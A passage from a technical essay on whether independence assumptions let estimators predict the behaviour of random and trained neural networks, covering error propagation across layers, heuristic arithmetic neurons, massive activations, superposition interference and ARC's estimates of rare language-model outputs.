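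Errors in those averages also fade more slowly in deep layers. Suppose an estimator has a small error in the mean of each neuron's weighted sum. ReLU multiplies the error by the probability that the neuron is active, and the next layer's weights, with variance 2/n, double the average squared error. In the first layer every neuron is active half the time, so the squared error is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. In deep layers about half the neurons are nearly always active and pass errors on unchanged, while the rest are nearly always off, so the factor is close to 2 × 1/2, or 1. At layer 16 it is about 0.9.

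Old errors therefore remain while each new layer adds its own. hyojun_kwon's analysis of Phase 1 likewise found that an error in the mean passes through the network at nearly full size. With the shifted ReLU, and weights rescaled to keep the variance steady, each layer would multiply such an error by about 0.73, so errors would fade. The contest used only ordinary ReLU, so it doesn't test this.

According to the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, errors from different layers partly cancel, so correcting an intermediate layer can make the final estimate worse.

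To test how much accurate intermediate values would help, Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer. The squared error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, 4.7 times better than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. Most of the error at depth 32 therefore came from inaccuracies in the values the method passed from layer to layer.

### Neurons that switch together

If a neuron is active on every input, ReLU leaves its average unchanged, and if it is never active, its output is always zero. An estimator can handle both cases exactly. Its formulas introduce errors only for neurons whose sums are positive on some inputs and negative on others.

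The same census includes one participant's analysis, which found that about 66 of the 256 neurons had means within two standard deviations of the threshold. These neurons accounted for about 97.5% of the error from the analytic approximation. The count of 66 is plausible, since the formula for wide networks predicts that about a quarter of the neurons will be that close to the threshold at depth 32.

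These neurons also depend on one another. Team SOX found that neurons near the threshold tend to cross it on the same inputs, and that the correlations between them grow with depth. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time. If they are independent, both are active on 25% of inputs, but if their sums are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, both are active on 43%. An estimator that describes each neuron separately cannot represent this difference, even if it has the correct distribution for each one.

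### Dependence among three neurons

Tracking covariances captures some of this joint behaviour, but 504aldo's experiments show that it isn't enough at depth 16. Adding third cumulants reduced the squared error by a factor of nearly 90, but took about 20 times as much computation.

The ReLU step in 504aldo's method uses only third cumulants in which a neuron appears at least twice, κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ), including each neuron's own skewness. There are about n² of these, so storing them alone could save a lot of computation. But the next layer's weights mix all the neurons, so most of the terms in a new sum's skewness involve three different neurons. At width 1,024 there are about 180 million such triples. The dependence within each triple is small, but when 504aldo discarded the three-neuron cumulants for contributions from older layers, the squared error became 45 times larger.

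Each ReLU layer creates new three-way dependence among neurons, which later weights carry forward. 504aldo found that leaving out one earlier layer's contribution made the final squared error about four times larger. This qualifies the fourth step of the argument for independence, in which each new layer mixes the neurons again. The mixing spreads existing dependence over many combinations of neurons but does not remove it, so an estimator that ignores dependence from earlier layers loses accuracy with depth.

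## Whether trained models compute with many weak heuristics

Random weights ensure that a model's components are small and weakly related, but training doesn't guarantee that they stay that way, so researchers have to look inside trained models to check.

A model computes with many weak heuristics if many components contribute to the answer, each supplies a small share, and their contributions depend only weakly on one another. These three claims need separate measurements, since a model could meet the first two and fail the third. Removing components shows how many matter. The size of each share depends on how much that contribution varies over inputs, and measuring dependence requires the correlations between contributions.

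### Neurons that do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, numbers or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. In each layer, attention heads copy information between these vectors, and an MLP adds the weighted outputs of its neurons to each vector. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit of the right answer is therefore roughly a sum of contributions from many neurons, as the argument requires.

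To find the important neurons, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one prompt, replaced a single neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. Few neurons had a large effect. Llama3-8B still answered correctly when they kept only the 200 most important neurons (about 1.5%) in each of 16 layers and held the other neurons in those layers at their average values.

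They then compared each important neuron with a list of simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first operand. If a pattern covered k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron had the strongest effect and counted how many fitted the pattern. An overlap of 60% counted as a match. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator implemented at least one heuristic. The test is fairly lenient, because a neuron needs to match only one of many patterns and the researchers chose the types of pattern by inspecting neurons.

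Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Removing the neurons that best fitted a particular prompt lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer, or a few hundred in all, brought accuracy close to zero.

Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics than prompts it got right, but those heuristics contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. The total contribution seems to matter more than the number of matching heuristics.

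The relevant number of terms for an estimator is therefore a few hundred per layer, not the full width of about 14,000. Suppose 200 independent neurons contribute equally and each is active on 5% of prompts. The skewness of their sum is about 0.29, and the sum exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about twice as often as a Gaussian would. With all 14,000 neurons contributing, the skewness would be about 0.03. Real neurons have unequal effects, which further lowers the effective number of terms.

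### The same neurons in code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. They ranked the neurons of three Llama-3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately for each format. The rankings for the three formats agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreement fell when more neurons were included.

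They next kept only the neurons that all three rankings shared and held the other late-layer neurons at their average values. For addition and subtraction, taking the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer from each ranking restored nearly all of Llama-3-8B's performance. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

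In a further experiment, they took problems that the model solved when written as code or words but failed when written as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. At most 800 neurons across 16 layers therefore carried enough information to correct the answer.

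The study shows that the heuristics are not specific to one prompt format, so an estimator that had computed how these neurons depend on one another might be able to reuse the result for other formats. But the neurons' roles are less stable across formats than their importance. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons received the same heuristic label in all three formats.

### Earlier evidence from Othello and factual recall

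A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes a 25-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal when it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 board patterns allow such a move. The researchers found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detect a group of these patterns for one square.

Removing one such neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly changed the probabilities for other squares. This is the most direct evidence here that individual contributions are small. Neurons in the final layer, however, suppress moves, and removing one raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percentage points, an effect ten times as large.

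The researchers also had the impression that heuristics often cancel one another out. If so, an independence-based estimator would overestimate the variance of their sum. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, and this shared cause probably makes them correlated over a game.

One reader pointed out that the obvious way to reconstruct the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers. Applying many rules in parallel may be the best such a network can do. The researchers worry that the model is much too large for its task and could therefore memorise more heuristics than a typical language model.

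Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of what the prompt asks for. Others attend to the word "country" and raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and the MLPs also raise the logits of many countries. The model predicts "Italy" because all of these components raise its logit. The computation is additive, but much of it comes from a small number of heads.

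Chughtai and colleagues call these mechanisms independent, meaning that each adds separately to the logit. They don't claim statistical independence, but their toy example happens to have it. To recognise multiples of 6, one circuit adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For a random whole number the two conditions are independent, so multiplying their probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, gives the correct probability of 1/6.

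The example shows that useful contributions can be uncorrelated if each supplies a different part of the answer. The 100 heuristics in the earlier example were correlated because each was a noisy guess at the same answer. Trained models could contain both kinds.

The table sets out which of the three claims each study measured.

| Study | Number of contributors | Size of each contribution | Correlation between contributors |
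|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 200 per layer, 3,200 per operator | Effect of patching single neurons and removing groups | No measurement |
| Naganna and colleagues | Neurons shared by the top 50 to 500 per layer | Effect of patching single neurons and removing groups | No measurement |
| *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* | 610 pattern neurons | 1.5 points of probability in middle layers, 15 in the last | No measurement |
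| Chughtai and colleagues | Four mechanisms, with a few leading heads | Contribution of each head to the logit | No measurement |

Even the third column only partly measures how the variance of the sum is divided among neurons, which is what matters for the argument. Setting a neuron to zero removes its whole contribution, including any part that is the same for every input. A constant contribution can be vital to the model but adds nothing to the variance of the sum. None of these studies reports shares of variance, which could be used to calculate an effective number of terms.

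### Massive activations and critical weights

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a handful of channels in language models, or entries in a token's vector, that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. There are usually fewer than ten such channels, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). If one of 4,096 entries is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for 99.6% of the vector's squared length.

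Massive activations seem to contradict the claim that every contribution is small. An estimator could still treat them as part of the mean, because they are largely unchanged from one input to the next and so add little variance. They usually sit on the first token, and in McClendon and colleagues' tests the same three channels were largest in ten unrelated passages.

Whether a token develops a massive activation is harder to estimate. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on one channel in the input to a particular MLP. When the channel's value is extreme enough, the MLP's output grows roughly as the square of its input and the massive activation appears. The average output then depends on how often a single number becomes extreme, so a large width doesn't help with the estimate. *A Single Layer to Explain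 Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, from which they spread to later layers.

The affected channels also spike together, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), so they are strongly dependent. And transformers rescale each vector by its overall size before passing it to the next layer's components, so a massive activation shrinks all the other entries at once, which gives them a shared cause.

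Random weights don't produce this pattern. McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels of Pythia-410m by size and found that the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking rose from close to 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed had no top-three channels in common, so an estimator would have to find the dominant channels separately in each model. Dominant channels may be avoidable. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Park and others, who replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers.

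Some individual weights, called super weights, are also critical, because removing just one can wreck a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measured the activations that such weights multiply in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, over 100 prompts. These activations averaged 41 to 52 times the layer's mean in three of the 24 layers, and 5 to 10 times in most layers. A weight that multiplies an activation 50 times the mean contributes 50 times as much as an equal weight that multiplies an average activation. As with massive activations, the harm to an estimator depends on how much of that contribution varies between prompts, which these figures don't show.

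### Computation in sequence

Some networks appear to compute in steps that depend on one another. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In certain positions, the network internally represents the best future moves and relies on those representations to choose its current move.

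A sum of small terms describes such a calculation poorly. If a later step uses the result of an earlier one, an error in the earlier step can change the whole answer. An estimator has to account for a few specific dependences, as it had to with the shared input in Christiano and colleagues' three-input circuit. Jenner and colleagues' evidence covers only some positions, so the same network may also use many simple heuristics.

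The arithmetic models also have a bottleneck. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. The thousands of late neurons receive the operands through these few heads, so a change in one head's output affects many neurons at once.

### Correlations between neurons

Some arithmetic heuristics are correlated by definition. For a random sum, "between 150 and 180" and "even" are almost independent, but two overlapping ranges can be strongly correlated. If one neuron is active for results from 150 to 180, another for results from 160 to 190, and each is active on 5% of prompts, their correlation is about 0.66. Naganna and colleagues labelled 387 of the shared addition neurons as detectors of a range of results. Each range spans at least ten numbers and there are only about 1,000 possible answers,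 so many must overlap.

Other arithmetic heuristics are independent in pairs but dependent in larger groups. For example, the parities of the first operand, the second operand and their sum are related in exactly the same way as the three coins described earlier.

Thousands of such neurons cannot all be mutually independent. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300, which gives 90,601 pairs for each operator. At most 16 yes-or-no patterns with even odds can be mutually independent over that many equally likely pairs, because 17 would need at least 2¹⁷, or 131,072, pairs. A sum of thousands of neurons could still be close to Gaussian, but only if the unavoidable dependences largely cancel.

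Direct measurements are scarce. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports correlations between neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who performed an action and who received it. Over a set of annotated sentences, the average correlation was 0.24 between neurons for the same role and 0.10 between neurons for different roles.

Correlations that large can make an estimate that assumes independence much too low. For example, if 100 such neurons, 20 for each of five roles, have equal variances and all push the output in the same direction with equal weights, the variance of their total is 13.6 times the independence estimate. If each role's neurons push together but the direction for each role is random, the expected variance is still 5.6 times the estimate. The ratios for a whole layer may be lower, because the researchers' selection method favours neurons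 that vary together.

Other studies compute correlations between neurons for different purposes and discard the signs, which an estimator would also need. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts two neurons as redundant if the absolute value of their correlation exceeds 0.8. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) also uses absolute values, to group neurons that respond to rare words. None of these studies gives comparable figures for the features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a larger number of rarely active features.

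### How training aligns weights with correlations

Random weights rarely line up with the correlations between neurons, but gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to produce weights that do.

Take a neuron with the weighted sum z = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. After one training example, gradient descent changes each weight by −ηδxⱼ, where η is the step size and δ measures how the error responds to z. On a later input x′, this change adds

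−ηδ Σⱼ xⱼx′ⱼ

to the neuron's sum. If the two inputs activate similar neurons, most of the n products have the same sign and their total grows in proportion to n. Terms with random signs would give a total of order √n. At width 1,024, the difference is a factor of 32.

If neurons tend to be active together when the error has a particular sign, training moves their weights in the same direction over many examples. Correlated neurons that help with the same task therefore end up with weights of the same sign.

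*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes this as a change from central-limit scaling to law-of-large-numbers scaling, and warns that one can no longer assume weights and activations are independent once training starts. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) expresses the growth as a power of the width. The theory of infinitely wide networks predicts a power of 1 for the product of weight changes and activations, compared with 1/2 if the two were uncorrelated.

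Even partial alignment matters. Return to the example in which every pair of n neurons has a correlation of 0.01, and let s be the share of a weight vector's squared length that lies along the direction in which all the neurons rise together. If the weight vector has length 1, the variance of the weighted sum is

0.99 + 0.01ns.

For random weights, s averages 1/n, so the variance averages 1, which matches the independence estimate. If training raises s to 10%, the variance is about 2 at width 1,000 and 11 at width 10,000. The independence estimate is still 1, so its error grows with width.

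Some evidence suggests that alignment in real models involves few directions. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) trained Llama-style models at six widths and calculated an "effective alignment dimension" from their activations and gradients. This dimension rose from about 3 or 4 at width 512 to 9 or 10 at width 3,072. Gradients determine how weights change, so this suggests that training pushes weights along a small number of shared directions. The evidence is indirect because the measurement doesn't compare the trained weights with the correlations between neurons.

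Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found alignment in the weights themselves. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, to record which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together received related directions, so that "December" in a passage helps reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was strongest when compression was severe or when training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Sharing directions lets the network reconstruct the words with smaller weights.

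A simplified case shows how this affects an independence-based estimator. Suppose an autoencoder with m neurons and no activation function reconstructs d words, which have equal variance and whose correlations confine them to m dimensions. Prieto and colleagues note that the best solution reconstructs word i as Σⱼ Pᵢⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ records the presence of word j and P is the projection onto those m dimensions. This reconstruction is exact, so it has the same variance as the word. An estimator that treats the words as independent instead gives that variance times Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ², which equals Pᵢᵢ and averages m/d. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the estimate is typically about a tenth of the true variance.

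Real text fits this case only approximately, and Prieto and colleagues did not study a language model. A direct test would compare the actual variance of each neuron's weighted sum over real text with the variance expected under independence, then repeat the comparison with the neuron's weights shuffled. If the excess variance disappeared after shuffling, that would mean the trained weights are aligned with the correlations. None of these studies reports such a test.

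## When interference between superposed features behaves as noise

Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders had to represent more words than they had neurons, so the words had to share directions. Researchers call this superposition, and many think language models rely on it too. When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. The simplest way for an independence-based estimator to handle interference is to treat it as random noise of a known size. Whether that works depends on which directions training gives the features and which features occur together.

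### How much random directions overlap

Let a be the vector of a layer's d activations, and give each feature j a direction wⱼ of length 1. If fⱼ is 1 when feature j is present and 0 when it is absent, then a = Σⱼ fⱼwⱼ. A later neuron can read feature i by taking the dot product of a with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ·a = fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ,

where the sum runs over every feature except i. The sum is the interference. Each wᵢ·wⱼ is an overlap, which is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

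In d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can come close. The overlap of two random directions averages 0 and has a mean square of 1/d, so its typical size is d^(−1/2), or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. If s features with random directions are present, their overlaps with feature i have mixed signs, and the interference has a variance of about s/d.

With d = 1,000 and s = 20, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.14. Suppose a neuron treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. Interference pushes the reading of an absent feature above this threshold about 2 times in 10,000. If the layer represents 100,000 features, this produces about 20 false readings per input, as many as there are features present. Extra width reduces these errors very quickly. Doubling d to 2,000 lowers the expected number to about 0.03 per input.

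These figures average over random directions, but a trained network's directions are fixed, so the interference varies only because different inputs contain different features. If the same 20 features always occurred together, they would cause the same interference every time. Most other features would be unaffected in practice, but about 20 of them, the same ones each time, would give a false reading whenever the group appeared.

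Training can also give the overlaps the same sign. Suppose each of the 20 features overlaps the target feature by +0.03. That is a typical size for random directions, so no pair looks unusual. But whenever all 20 occur together, they add 0.6 to the reading, which is enough to cross the threshold. If the signs were random, the chance that all 20 overlaps would be positive is about one in a million.

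An estimator that treated the features as independent would miss this. If each of the 20 is present on 1% of inputs and nothing else interferes, at least 17 must be present at once for the reading to exceed 0.5. The probability of that is about 10⁻³¹ if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if the 20 always occur together.

### Theories of computing in superposition

Several theories show that a network can compute with features in superposition if few are present at once and their interference stays small. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each feature is 0 or 1 and that at most s features are present on any input, and it requires every feature's reading to be within a small error ε of its true value on every such input.

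Their main example is a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and make it fire when at least two of them are present. To read the AND of one pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

If only one feature of the pair is present, a third feature can make some of those neurons fire by mistake. Random wiring connects the third feature to only a few of them, so the average hardly changes. With d neurons, the error is of order s²/√d, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed s and ε, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the input features are themselves in superposition.

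Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights already contains all these ANDs in readable form. To read the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights from both features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. They point out that a feature can therefore be readable even if the network never uses it. So a readable feature isn't necessarily worth tracking in an estimator.

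Computing over several layers is harder because each layer's errors enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues solve this by alternating the computing layers with layers that correct errors. A network of width d can then emulate a circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, at any depth polynomial in the circuit's width. The emulation works on all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs.

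That exception may matter more for real data than for the theorem. The theorem counts all sparse combinations of features equally, but related features tend to occur together in real data, so a negligible fraction of the possible combinations could account for a large share of actual inputs. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

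### Errors that build up over layers

In 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel outlined a more general construction, which packs many small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Their calculation of how errors pass through several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects it.

Suppose a network with n neurons per layer has T circuits, each k neurons wide, and at most z of them are active on any input. Tk is larger than n, so the circuits have to share neurons. An active circuit's signal leaks into the inactive circuits that share its neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the network, so in the next layer they carry some of that signal back into active circuits. This error first appears in the second layer, so a test with one computing layer would miss it.

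If nothing suppressed the noise, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Tk/n), which is more than 1. The corrected construction uses ReLU to keep neurons at zero when only inactive circuits use them. The error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer onwards, is then about

√((l − 1)zTk²/n²).

For example, suppose a network of width 10,000 holds 10,000 circuits of width 10, with two active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the error without suppression would grow 10,000-fold over eight layers. With suppression, it is 0.14 of the signal at layer 2 and 0.4 at layer 9. The construction can hold up to about n²/(z²k²) circuits, apart from logarithmic factors. A layer that only stored features, without computing with them, could hold a number of features that grows exponentially with n.

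This noise suits an independence-based estimator because it is a sum of many small, uncorrelated leaks. In the example, if each circuit neuron is copied onto five network neurons, about 500 circuits carry a leak. The authors therefore treat the total as roughly Gaussian.

But the leaks are uncorrelated only because of how the authors place the circuits. They assume that different circuits have uncorrelated weights. They put neurons from the same circuit on separate network neurons, because those neurons tend to be active together, and let any two circuits share at most one network neuron. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up, also relies on this limit on sharing.

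They also have to reshuffle, at every layer, which circuits share neurons, which they realised only when they wrote the code. Without reshuffling, the circuits that receive the largest leaks from an active circuit can also leak the most back into it, so the errors are much larger. They add that circuits doing similar things may have errors that add up systematically instead of randomly.

Trained networks don't necessarily follow this design. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, every neuron in a network trained to compute pairwise ANDs helps to compute every output. A researcher who worked on *Circuits in Superposition 2* found similarly dense connections in networks with one computing layer. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers, training produced sparse connections instead. She describes this evidence as very preliminary,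 but it suggests that deeper networks may learn to keep their circuits separate.

### How training places features

Experiments with small autoencoders in 2022 had already shown that training often places two features in opposite directions, with an overlap of −1, rather than scattering features at random. When only one of them is present, the other's output is −1 before ReLU, which turns it into the correct value of 0. When both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. If each is present on 1% of inputs and they are independent, they cancel on 1 input in 10,000, but if they never occur together, they never cancel. The weights are the same in both cases, so an estimator needs the rate at which the two features occur together to determine how often the network fails.

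Training put positively correlated features at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't. When space was even tighter, it merged them into one direction. Features that often occur together can therefore interfere with one another less than they would if their directions were random.

The number of neurons also affects how feature directions are arranged. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 synthetic features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six neurons, the directions formed a matching ring. With six to ten neurons, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 they were at right angles. The correlations alone are therefore not enough to predict how the features overlap, so the overlaps have to be computed from the weights.

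In the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, overlaps often helped. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly separate directions. The network could hardly reconstruct any of these words when it appeared alone, but in real passages the network recovered more than half of each word's variance. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

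The overlaps here line up as in the example of 20 features, but they are useful because the related words are evidence that "Beatles" is present. When the related words appear without "Beatles", a negative constant and ReLU suppress the false reading. But in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.1 to prevent false readings when the group appears alone would also make the network miss the target whenever it appeared without the group.

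One network can combine both kinds of superposition. In an autoencoder with 800 neurons, Prieto and colleagues could recover the 522 most frequent words without ReLU but needed it to recover another 4,073. The effect of an overlap also depends on which other words are present. "December" alone helps to reconstruct "Christmas", but when all 12 months are present, their contributions almost cancel.

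*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures how much the data determine where features are placed. For each setting, the researchers trained ten networks and compared the overlaps between the same pairs of features across networks. With 30 features in 10 dimensions, the correlation between one network's overlaps and another's was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when the correlations extended across all the features.

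When features are unrelated, chance largely decides which ones overlap, so it is reasonable to treat the overlaps as random. If features are correlated, however, the data can determine most of the overlaps. An estimator then can't treat the signs of the overlaps as random, because the same correlations determine both which features occur together and how their directions overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data, and warns that treating features as independent directions loses information.

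### Interference in a small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study by Anthropic researchers, looks for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text. All information passed between the model's parts goes through a vector of 256 numbers, far fewer than its 4,096 possible tokens.

The researchers approximated the MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied the weight matrices together to find which tokens attend to which, and how each token, position and feature directly affects the other features and the outputs. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights". All these effects pass through the same 256 numbers, so many of the virtual weights are only by-products of overlapping directions. They call a virtual weight an "interference weight" if it is irrelevant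 or harmful to the model's predictions.

One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The three main paths to the output also give their highest scores to wrong tokens ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). But the interference differs between paths, and "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up.

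The researchers used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's predictions. The weights from "IN" to the possible next tokens had roughly Gaussian sizes, with a median about a third of the largest. Their effects on predictions varied far more, with a median 1/10,000 of the largest. A large weight has little effect if its target is never a plausible continuation when its source is present.

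Most of the weights had little effect on the model's loss, its average prediction error. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were about ten times as large as those of any harmful weight.

This suggests that an estimator might be able to ignore most interference. But the researchers chose which weights to remove by running the model on real text, so an estimator that works from the weights alone would need another source of information about which features and tokens occur together. The remaining 15% also amount to about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

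Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested a related measure on a network whose intended circuit they knew. A weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit.

The language model also contains dependent contributions that cancel. One feature that responds to line breaks receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. The two contributions vary a lot, but they are strongly anti-correlated and their sum is roughly constant. If two contributions have equal variance and a correlation of −0.9, for example, treating them as independent overestimates the variance of their sum by a factor of ten.

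### Vaintrob's frozen noise

Vaintrob gives a reason to expect that unrelated features will be placed nearly at random. In *A Tale of Three Theories* (2026), an informal account of joint work, he trains a network to remove Gaussian noise from a list of 3,072 numbers, of which two or three are originally 1 and the rest are 0. The network has to recover the original list through a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. The data are symmetric and effectively unlimited, so irregularities in the trained weights can't come from the data.

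When Vaintrob gives the network more neurons than features, each neuron handles at most one feature and the weights take only a few distinct values. With more features than neurons, the incoming weights still cluster near 0, 1.5 and −1.5, but each neuron appears to take input from a random set of features.

In 1,024 dimensions, 3,072 directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Vaintrob compares this to frustration in physics, where a system can't satisfy all its constraints at once. If three magnets form a triangle and each pair has lower energy when pointing in opposite directions, at least one pair must still be aligned. A large grid of such triangles has a vast number of equally good arrangements. Similarly, Vaintrob's theory implies that almost any random arrangement of the directions does nearly as well as the best one, and he reports that random arrangements explain the trained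 weights well.

The random pattern also shifts individual weights slightly away from the centres of their clusters. Vaintrob describes this as frozen noise, because it is fixed after training but still follows statistical laws. His theory predicts that the shifts become Gaussian in very large networks. In the experiment, the central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer two had some further structure, which he attributes partly to the network's modest size.

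In a footnote, Vaintrob adds that all the non-zero weights into one neuron share a sign. Two features that feed the same neuron then push it in the same direction, so even here the overlaps between their incoming weights are mostly positive rather than random in sign. An estimator would have to account for the average overlap before treating the rest as noise.

The experiment also uses an unusual activation function and loss, which Vaintrob chose to simplify the theory. With more standard choices, some groups of weights depended on one another, and the theory had to describe them in pairs. He leaves correlated features and networks with more layers to future work.

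His result fits the comparison of trained networks, where overlaps were hardly consistent from one network to the next when the inputs were uncorrelated. Both findings support treating interference between unrelated features as noise, once the average overlap is included, but they don't justify doing so for features that tend to occur together.

### What an estimator has to track

By the earlier formula for the variance of a weighted sum, an estimator must account for which features occur together and for both the signs and the sizes of their overlaps with the target.

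Tracking this separately for every pair would take a lot of computation, since 100,000 features have about 5 billion pairs. But the covariances between the layer's activations combine the effects of all those pairs. A layer with 1,000 activations has only 500,500 variances and covariances, and they determine the variance of every reading. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 therefore doesn't have to identify any features.

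An estimate with the right variance can still give the wrong probability, as with the 100 heuristics that tracked the same answer. Suppose random interference with a standard deviation of 0.14 is always present, and the group of 20 features adds another 0.6 on 1% of inputs. The table gives three estimates of how often the reading of an absent feature exceeds 0.5.

| Method | Probability of a false reading |
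|---|---|
| Treating all features as independent | 0.00025 |
| Gaussian with the correct variance | 0.00065 |
| Separate calculations with and without the group | 0.0078 |

The last figure is correct, and it is 12 times the covariance-based estimate. To reach it, an estimator has to use the fact that the 20 features form a group. If there are many groups but they seldom occur together, the estimator can handle them one at a time. The number of calculations then grows in proportion to the number of groups instead of doubling with each added group.

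The estimator must also account for how often the groups occur in the inputs it is applied to, which may differ from how often they occur in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that when correlations differ from those in training, interference lines up less well with the signal. Related words that usually help the network recognise "Beatles" could cause false readings in texts that rarely mention the band.

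## Attempts to estimate the behaviour of trained networks

ARC tried independence assumptions on trained language models before it had a method that beat sampling on random networks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models produce particular rare tokens. (This is Gabriel Wu, while Wilson Wu was among those who ran the tests on random networks.)

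### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. All three had vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and always output the token with the highest logit. The inputs were random token strings of eight types, such as English words, Spanish words or Python code, with each token drawn independently.

For each model and type of input, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) strings through the model to find the true probability of each output. They picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so tokens this rare would usually not appear in a plain sample.

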